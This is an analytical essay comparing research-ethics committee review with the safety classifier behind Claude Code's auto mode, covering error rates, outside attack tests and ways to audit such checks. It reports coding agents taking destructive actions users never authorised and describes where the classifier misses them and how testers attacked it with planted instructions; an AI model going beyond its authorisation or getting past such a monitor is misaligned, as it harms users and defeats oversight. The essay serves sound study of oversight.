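Since January 2018, NIH has required the non-exempt multi-site studies it funds in the United States to use a single review board. The revised Common Rule has a similar requirement for most multi-site research that federal agencies support.

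For trials that fall only under the Food and Drug Administration, such as a drug company's own, *Cooperative research* (1981) in the Code of Federal Regulations still lets institutions choose whether to rely on another board's review. The agency proposed requiring a single board's review in *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022). RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that a companion proposal would also let boards drop some annual reviews. The single-board rule was still a proposal in 2026. *New State Of Brief Explores the Future of IRB Review* (2026), from CTTI, a body that works on improving clinical trials, calls it a "potential expansion" and says that Operation TrialBlazer, a government drive to speed up trials, has renewed interest in it.

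### No favourite in India

In India, each hospital's committee normally reviews a multi-site trial separately. In *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, Noronha, Cherian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 researchers and 136 committee members with experience of such trials. Only 21% of the researchers and 31% of the members wanted to keep this system.

Researchers and committee members didn't agree on a replacement. Researchers most often chose a designated committee (30%), where one hospital's committee reviews the whole trial and the others look only at local matters. Committee members most often chose a joint meeting with representatives from every site (32%). Fewer in both groups chose a national or regional committee (22% of researchers and 16% of members).

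The respondents' worries fit what happened in the United States. About seven in ten in each group thought other hospitals could see a designated committee's decisions as one-sided. Around half expected national committees to be overloaded. Of the few researchers who had already been through some form of shared review, 56% said another review followed, the extra layer that Christian and colleagues had feared.

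These are opinions about arrangements that most respondents hadn't tried. The sample also leans towards people who care about ethics review, since about 12% of those invited directly replied. Still, reviewers were keener on the present system than the people waiting for their decisions were, and even most reviewers wanted a different system.

### How auto mode sorts an agent's actions

Claude Code's auto mode is triage with a model as the sorter. Anthropic has published the design in some detail. An action goes through these steps:

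1. Claude Code applies the developer's own permission rules and lets through tools that can only read or search. It ignores very broad allow rules, such as one for every Python program, while auto mode is on.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project, which the developer can review and reverse later.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including typed commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A quick first check answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
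4. If the first check objects, the same model considers the action again and reasons through it before answering.
5. If the second check objects too, Claude Code blocks the action, and the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user.
6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running with nobody there to ask, the program stops.

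The classifier applies more than twenty default rules, which cover actions such as permanently destroying data, sending it outside the company, switching off security logs and skipping the checks on shared systems. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. "Clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. The classifier blocks a few actions, such as sending passwords to an outside server, even if the user asks for them. A developer who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

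An ethics committee judges a study mainly from the applicant's description of it. Anthropic's classifier, by contrast, judges an agent's actions without the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes those explanations and the results the agent's tools returned, so the classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and hostile text in a web page can't reach the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, restoring the removed material made the classifier worse at catching agents that had gone too far.

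The drawback is that the classifier lacks context. In the earlier example, a developer asked her agent to reorganise the login code, and it proposed deleting every ".tmp" file. The classifier would receive her request and the delete command. It might well block the command because she never asked for any deletion, but it would have no more information than she did about whether another program needed the files.

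Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October it announced that most of its Claude apps would follow on those plans the next week, and that it would notify administrators of large organisations before changing their default.

### What the second check costs

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it published error rates for the first check alone and for both checks together.

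| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000 real ones) | Dangerous actions missed (of 52 real ones) | Data leaks missed (of 1,000 invented ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removes nearly all the false alarms, but it more than doubles the misses. Without it, false alarms would stop an agent so often that people would probably turn auto mode off.

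In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the history. Anthropic says it hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

The classifier's 17% miss rate comes from 52 actions, so the true figure could be from 9% to 30%. It can't be compared with the 16.7% of exempt protocols that needed review, because the 17% is a share of dangerous actions, while the 16.7% is a share of all the protocols the boards exempted. If ten actions in 10,000 are dangerous and the classifier misses 17% of them, about one in 6,000 of the actions it allows is dangerous.

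Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action by hand. In its later experiment, the classifier caught 89% of planted commands and people caught far fewer, which suggests that not many users check that carefully.

### The flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked at sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent's actions did and how explicitly the user had asked for them.

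Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

This is better evidence than an experiment in one way, because the code and the damage were real. But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and we don't know what share of all sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. That matters a great deal. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind:

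| | Sessions flagged | Serious harm among flagged sessions | Sessions with serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 1,000 (1%) | 6.3% | 63 |
| Auto mode, flagged equally often | 1,000 (1%) | 2.4% | 24 |
| Auto mode, flagged three times as often | 3,000 (3%) | 2.4% | 72 |

The flagging rates here are invented. With Anthropic's percentages, auto mode would come out worse if its sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often. This is plausible, since auto mode lets agents work for longer, and a longer session contains more to flag. But a longer session also gets more done, so a fair comparison might count harm per hour of work, which would favour auto mode.

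The users differ as well. If people follow Anthropic's advice to review risky changes to live systems themselves, manual sessions will include more work that could cause serious damage, and manual approval will look worse than it is. But cautious people may also prefer manual approval, which would make it look better.

Anthropic could settle most of this by randomly assigning new accounts to one of the two modes and grading a random sample of all their sessions. People could still switch modes, but the two groups would start out alike.

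### An outside test

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier for two weeks by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo showed Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it again, including attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

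The classifier missed 7% of all the attacks, down from 12%. Part of that drop could come from fixing the particular attacks Apollo had shared. The unseen attacks are the fairer test, and the improvement carried over to them. The classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, and newly missed about 2% of those it used to catch. The 7% is for attacks written to defeat the classifier, so the rate in ordinary work could be quite different.

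A second outside test is weak evidence for triage. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with every prompt and check switched off. The models resisted nearly all of them on their own, which left almost nothing for auto mode to catch.

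### Who checks the sorter?

After triage, the risk in the decisions people no longer see depends on how well those decisions were sorted. If a board wrongly exempts a study, no committee member reviews it. A command that a classifier wrongly allows will run, and the developer may never notice it among hundreds of others. People who review only the flagged cases can correct false alarms, but they can't catch what was wrongly let through.

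A shared classifier also makes the same mistake for everyone, as in the case of the 100 hospitals, whereas different developers overlook different things. Users of the same version of auto mode all depend on the same classifier, so an attacker who finds one command that gets past it may be able to use that command on many machines.

That is a serious objection, but a sorter is much easier to check than a crowd of tired people. Hall and colleagues found the ten wrongly exempted studies by going back through a few hundred old decisions. After GAO recommended in 2023 that the government find ways to measure how well boards protect people, an HHS summary listed audits of past decisions and mock protocols among the options. Software is even easier to test. A company can rerun the same thousand dangerous commands after every change to the classifier, which nobody could do with a thousand developers.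 When the company fixes a fault, the fix applies to every user at once.

Checking a random sample of allowed actions would be a slow way to find dangerous ones, because there are so few. A better sample would be the actions that the first check in Anthropic's two-step design flags but the second allows. If ten of 10,000 actions were dangerous, Anthropic's published error rates imply that this group would contain about 810 actions, about one of them dangerous. A random sample of 810 allowed actions would have only about a one-in-seven chance of including any dangerous ones.

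Somebody still has to read the 810, and Anthropic's testers were catching only about 5% of dangerous commands after their fiftieth prompt. An auditor has some advantages over them, since she has no deadline to finish the coding task, can take a break, and can look up what the command did. But she reviews the command after it has run, so if an agent has deleted a customer database, the audit can only help prevent it from happening again.

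## Improving the reviews that remain

Triage leaves human reviewers with fewer decisions, but it doesn't make them better at the ones they keep. Universities and hospitals have tried to improve those decisions with performance reports, advice for applicants, courses for committee members and, more recently, language models that read the paperwork. Whether a reform worked depends on which of five things improved:

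- Speed: the time between a request and the decision.
- Completeness: how much of what the rules require is in the application and gets examined in the review.
- Agreement: how often different reviewers give the same answer to the same request, after correcting for chance.
- Catch rate: the share of dangerous requests that reviewers refuse.
- Protection from harm: how many injuries or losses the review prevents.

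Improving one aspect of a review can make another worse. If the committee in the kidney trial hadn't asked about fainting, the hospital would have had its answer sooner, but the patients would have known less about the risk.

### 807 trials at five California campuses

The directors of the review boards at five University of California campuses pooled their 2014 records on 807 drug and device trials for *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards*. They found that approval took longer where each staff member handled more protocols, and less time where more of the staff held a professional certificate in running ethics reviews. Accreditation, in which an outside body certifies a university's whole system for protecting participants, wasn't associated with faster approval.

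It's hard to know what caused these differences, because there are only five offices to compare and a campus with well-trained staff may be unusual in other ways too. For example, at two campuses half of the trials needed at least three extra reviews, such as a check on biological safety or on who would pay for treatment, and the median approval time was 85 days. At the other three, only 15% of trials needed that many, and the median was 58 days.

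Some committees were also much slower than others. Three of the 15 accounted for 82% of the unusually slow committee reviews, although they handled only 30% of the studies. The directors suggest that the causes may include heavy workloads, unfamiliar subjects and members who compete to find errors. If competition was the cause, the slowest committees may have been catching the most problems.

During the study, each director received a monthly report that gave the number of new cases and listed possible data-entry errors. The error rate fell from 6% in the first month to under 0.01% by the ninth. The median time to approve a trial also fell, from 103 days in the first quarter to 62 in the third, and the directors present this as evidence that frequent feedback is valuable.

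The reports probably caused the fall in data-entry errors, since they pointed to particular entries for staff to correct. The evidence that they also shortened approval times is much weaker, because every campus received them and there was no control group. Offices might have hired more staff that year, sponsors might have submitted simpler trials, or people might have worked faster because they knew somebody was timing them.

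The way the directors selected trials could also have produced much of the fall. They included only trials that both arrived and won approval in 2014. A trial submitted in mid-February had more than ten months to qualify, while one submitted in mid-August had 138 days, so the slowest of the later trials dropped out of the data. (The quarters almost certainly refer to submission dates, because a trial that arrived after 1 January couldn't have spent 103 days in review by the end of March.)

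If approval always took between 10 and 200 days, with every length equally likely, the median for trials submitted in mid-February would be 105 days. For trials submitted in mid-August, the study would include only those approved within 138 days, so the median would be 74 days, which is 31 days lower even though no one worked faster.

A fairer test would send the reports to some randomly chosen campuses and follow every trial until its decision, though it would still measure only speed. The directors acknowledge that they didn't try to define review quality, and that a delay can be appropriate when a protocol needs revision.

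### A 60-day target in Thailand

The Thai committee described in *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* measured its own performance from 2010 to 2013. It tracked membership, workload, days to approval and the issues that members raised. New clinical studies took an average of 111 days to approve in 2010, 76 in 2011, 102 in 2012 and 77 in 2013, which is not a steady improvement. The committee approved only 10 to 19 of these studies a year, so a few slow ones could shift the average a lot.

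The committee aimed to approve studies within 60 days and missed that target for 49% of 264 new studies. It missed the target much more often when members had raised certain issues:

| Issue | Late when members raised it | Late when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Research methods | 54% | 12% |
| Informed consent | 68% | 19% |
| Balance of risks and benefits | 70% | 38% |

A study with more faults should attract more questions and take longer to fix, so these figures don't show that the questions were unnecessary. They do show that a committee could most easily meet its target by asking less about consent and risk. A committee that tracks how long its reviews take therefore also needs to count the problems it catches.

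### Advice for applicants

Poor applications cause some delays, so helping researchers write better ones might save time without weakening the review. Columbia University hired a member of its review board's staff to advise researchers on their applications and how to answer the board's objections. Abedin, Teller and colleagues (2020) report in *A personalized Institutional Review Board Liaison Service* that this adviser held 501 consultations in two and a half years, and that none of the 215 responses to a satisfaction survey was negative.

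Satisfaction isn't one of the five improvements. Abedin and colleagues also looked at a random sample of 67 protocols. The board returned 25 of them after the consultation, and for eight of those it raised a topic the researchers had already discussed with the adviser. Some teams hadn't followed the advice. The board approved half of the 67 protocols within nine days and about three quarters within 19, although the paper's abstract gives 73% within 14 days.

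Without a comparison group, these numbers can't show whether the advice helped. Abedin and colleagues considered comparing the protocols with ones from researchers who hadn't used the service, but decided the studies varied too much to match. Researchers who ask for help may have unusually difficult studies or be unusually careful.

*Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* (Dixon-Woods, Foy and colleagues, 2016) evaluated an English experiment in which three "ethics officers" worked with six committees from May to November 2013. Eighteen similar committees carried on as usual, as a comparison group. Before each meeting, an officer read the applications, contacted the researchers about any problems and discussed how to fix them. The officer could then tell the committee what the researchers had agreed to change. This reassurance was meant to help committees approve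 more studies immediately, with conditions, instead of giving a provisional opinion and checking the changes later.

| | Same months of 2012 | During the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional opinions, committees with an officer | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| Provisional opinions, other committees | 63.3% | 68.6% |
| Average days to a final opinion, committees with an officer | 33.3 | 32.0 |
| Average days to a final opinion, other committees | 32.6 | 32.9 |

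The committees with officers did slightly better, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

The scheme also didn't run as planned. For 31 of 100 applications with full records, the officer and the researcher never spoke before the meeting. Even when they did, the researcher couldn't correct the application before the committee read it, because the computer system had locked it at submission. The committees asked for about as many changes as before, 6.7 per application compared with 6.4. Dixon-Woods and colleagues suggest that committees may see a long list of issues as a sign of their own diligence.

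### Faults that only one reader noticed

The officers were better at finding problems than at saving time. They identified issues in 87 of the 100 applications. In consent documents, such as the patient information sheet, the officer and the committee both found a problem in 17 applications. Only the officer found a problem in another 10, and only the committee did in another 15.

So the committees noticed a problem in only 17 of the 27 applications (63%) where the officer had found one. If the two readers noticed problems independently, their overlap also gives an estimate of how many applications had a problem in total. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping:

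applications with a problem ≈ (found by officer × found by committee) / found by both = (27 × 32) / 17 ≈ 51

The officers and the committee found 42 faults between them, and both missed an estimated nine or so more. The true number missed is probably higher, because some faults are obvious to everyone and the officers could speak to the committee. Both factors increase the overlap between their findings, which lowers the estimate. But many of these faults were wording errors that wouldn't have hurt anyone.

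Dixon-Woods and colleagues tested whether officers would make reviews faster and found no clear effect. But their data suggest that an officer might make reviews more complete, because a second reader found problems with the consent documents in ten applications where the committee had found none.

### Training the reviewers

Ethics courses are easy to evaluate badly. In *Effectiveness of a structured teaching program for the improvement of knowledge*, Ghimire, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested 161 committee members in Nepal before and immediately after a two-day course, with no control group. The average score rose from 18.2 to 20.6 out of 30. Before the course, 8% knew that researchers need training in good clinical practice before a clinical study; afterwards, 90% did. This shows that members could remember a rule they had just heard, but the study did not test whether they would notice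 a dangerous protocol six months later.

*Building research capacity in Botswana* (Barchi, Kasimatis-Singleton and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial that came closer to measuring a catch rate. The researchers enrolled 71 people, including academics and current or prospective committee members, and offered all of them seminars and an online course. They also e-mailed half of them a case to analyse each week for six weeks and gave each person comments on their answers.

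The final test described five research projects and listed 29 possible ethical issues, of which 15 were real. On average, participants picked 9.3 of the real issues (62%) and 4.1 of the 14 false ones (29%). People assigned to the weekly cases did no better on either measure. But only 41 of the 71 took this test, so the trial could easily have missed an effect.

Participants who completed all six cases chose about one fewer false issue than the others. They were probably also the most motivated, so the cases may not explain the difference. The 62% is probably higher than it would be in practice, because picking an issue from a list is easier than noticing it in a long protocol.

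Scientific journals have run more trials of this kind with their peer reviewers. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes one at the *British Medical Journal* in which reviewers who used a self-teaching package found more errors and recommended rejecting more papers, but the benefit didn't appear to last. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomised trials of training, mentoring and feedback, with 616 reviewers in all. It found no overall effect on the quality of their reports, though the results varied a lot between trials.

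These reviewers were looking for scientific errors, so they are only loosely comparable to ethics committees, and even less so to developers. But the trials give a company little reason to expect a single course on dangerous commands to protect its developers for long.

### Language models that read protocols

A language model could do some of the English officers' work before a researcher submits an application. Twelve of the applicants surveyed by Dixon-Woods and colleagues said they wanted help at that stage. *EthicAlly* (2025) presents a prototype for the social sciences and humanities that points out problems a committee would probably raise.

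*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested three models on the participant information sheets from six clinical trial applications. The models answered 32 standard questions about whether each sheet met the Health Research Authority's standards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate and found the most departures from the guidance. It took about seven minutes, compared with 14 for ChatGPT-4o and 23 for Microsoft Copilot. The test measured completeness, and a sheet that contains everything the guidance requires can still describe a dangerous trial.

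Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested a more basic skill, extracting facts from Japanese research documents, in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*. GPT-4o summarised a study's aims and background fully correctly in eight of ten attempts, and the older GPT-4 in three of ten. Both were right every time about the study's design and its risks and benefits. One person judged all the answers, and nobody compared them with a committee's review.

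Fukataki and colleagues also compared different instructions. With detailed instructions, GPT-4o listed the same two benefits to participants in all ten attempts, while with ordinary ones it listed three to eight. This consistency is useful, but a model could also leave out the same risk every time.

Much stronger models have replaced all of these, so the error rates are out of date. Neither evaluation tested whether a committee catches more dangers when it has a model's notes, which is a more lasting problem. To find out, researchers could add known faults to old protocols, give the notes to a random half of the committees, and count the faults each committee finds. Some of the faults should be ones the model missed, because members who trust the notes may stop looking for anything else.

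### Which improvements anyone measured

The table sorts these reforms by what their evaluations measured. It also includes two from earlier sections: the central cancer board and the English exercises in which several committees assess the same application.

| Measured | Reform | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Monthly reports, California | Median fell from 103 to 62 days | None |
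| Speed | Performance metrics, Thailand | No steady change | None |
| Speed | Ethics officers, England | No significant change | 18 similar committees |
| Speed | Central cancer board, US | Local approval 34 days sooner | Sites that hadn't joined |
| Completeness | Language models checking information sheets | Found departures from guidance | Other models |
| Agreement | Shared exercises, England | Showed how much committees differ, but not whether taking part reduces it | None |
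| Catch rate, on written cases | Weekly cases by e-mail, Botswana | No effect | Random assignment |
| Satisfaction | Advice service, Columbia | No negative responses | None |
| Knowledge | Two-day course, Nepal | Score rose from 18.2 to 20.6 out of 30 | None |

None of these evaluations measured protection from harm. The table omits checklists because the evidence here doesn't isolate their effect. Members of the Thai committee fill one in for every study, but the committee's metrics don't compare reviews with and without it.

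The results neither confirm nor refute the prediction that reforms improve speed more readily than detection. The English officers didn't clearly save time, and the extra cases in Botswana didn't clearly improve detection. The table has more rows on speed mainly because speed is easier to measure.

### Does committee review protect anyone?

Abbott and Grady reviewed the research on US boards in 2011 and found no study of whether review protects participants. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* was broader, covering 198 papers published up to 2014. Of these, 104 looked at the structures and procedures of committees, 54 at how long review took, and only seven at research participants. The review found no controlled trial of any ethics review procedure. Sixteen papers discussed the quality or effectiveness of committees' decisions, but none defined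 those terms in a measurable way.

Only two of the 198 papers followed committees' work over time. One traced the studies a British committee approved between 1970 and 1978 and found that researchers had completed 43% and abandoned 20%. Ethics review can itself get in the way of such research. Another team had trouble getting ethics approval to follow up approved studies because it hadn't asked the original researchers for permission to read their applications.

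The English experiment has since tested a review procedure in a controlled comparison, but it didn't measure harm. Official inspections don't either, and GAO found in 2023 that they reached few of the roughly 2,300 US boards. Each year, one agency aimed for three or four routine inspections, and the Food and Drug Administration averaged 133 inspections of all kinds.

In response to GAO's recommendation to look for ways to measure protection, the health department held several meetings, including a public panel in October 2024 that discussed four approaches. GAO then marked the recommendation as implemented but noted that the department "did not implement new approaches at this time", so how to measure protection is still an open question.

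One reason is that serious harm is rare, so a direct test would have to be very large. If 1% of approved studies caused a serious injury that better review could have prevented, and a reform halved that rate, a randomised trial would need about 4,700 studies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 24 committees in the English experiment received 743 applications in seven months, so they would need more than seven years to receive enough.

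Planted tests need far fewer cases. About 150 planted applications in each group would be enough to detect a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75%. A higher catch rate doesn't guarantee less harm, since the planted dangers may differ from the real ones. But a committee could measure its catch rate within a year or two, while it might take decades to learn whether it was preventing more injuries.

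### Six changes to agent approval

Tests of agent approval could be almost as small. A company would need about 185 testers in each group to detect a rise in the catch rate from 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers, to 25%. An experiment as large as Anthropic's could therefore compare the current prompt with four alternatives.

The committee evidence suggests trying six changes. In this table, "tested" means researchers have measured how a change affects which problems people catch when deciding whether to approve agent actions.

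| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Review plans more than steps | Untested |
| Show consequences instead of commands | Partly tested, in short studies with simulated tasks |
| Plant test requests | Tested as a measurement, untested as a way to keep people alert |
| Tell reviewers what they missed | Untested |
| Cap the requests each reviewer gets | Untested in people, though Turan has simulated it |
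| Compare reviewers on shared cases | Untested |

Reviewing the plan more carefully helps only if the plan includes the dangerous step. The plan for the login system didn't mention deleting ".tmp" files, so even a perfect review would have missed the problem. The software would therefore have to compare each action with the accepted plan and ask for approval again when the agent goes beyond it, as a hospital must when it makes a substantial change to a trial.

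For the deletion, the prompt could show the command's effect instead of just `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete`. The developer might see that the command would delete 214 files, that another program changed three of them in the last minute, and that none has a backup. She could then find a reason to refuse without investigating. Software can preview a deletion fairly easily, but not what happens after an e-mail leaves the company. The plain descriptions in Yan's study may have helped people refuse bad requests, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the short sessions.

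Planted test requests must have no effect if approved, and developers should know that they will sometimes see one. Suppose a developer answers 1,000 prompts a month and one in 100 is a test. If she catches two of the ten tests, her true catch rate could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. That range is too wide to judge one person, but a team of 50 would produce 500 results a month, enough for a useful average. The tests must resemble real dangers and keep changing, or people will learn to recognise them.

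When a developer approves a planted deletion, the software could immediately tell her what she missed. Evidence from other fields isn't encouraging, since the weekly comments in Botswana didn't help people find more issues. In the journal trials of feedback, reviewers saw only an editor's rating of their work, which is much less specific than being shown what they missed. Immediate feedback on a single command may work better, but a company should measure its effect before relying on it.

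A cap on requests needs a rule for any requests beyond it. If a developer's limit is 25 and the agent makes a 26th request, approving it automatically would create a security gap, and making the agent wait until the next day would give the developer a reason to turn prompts off. The request could instead go to a colleague, or the software could refuse it and have the agent look for a safer method. Nobody knows the right limit, and a cap may matter only in sessions much longer than those in Yan's study.

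A company could compare reviewers by showing everyone on a team the same 20 requests, some of which have a known right answer. If reviewers disagree about a command that would certainly destroy data, the prompt probably isn't showing the danger clearly enough. A better prompt won't help if they disagree about a question of policy, such as whether an agent should ever have full control of a machine.
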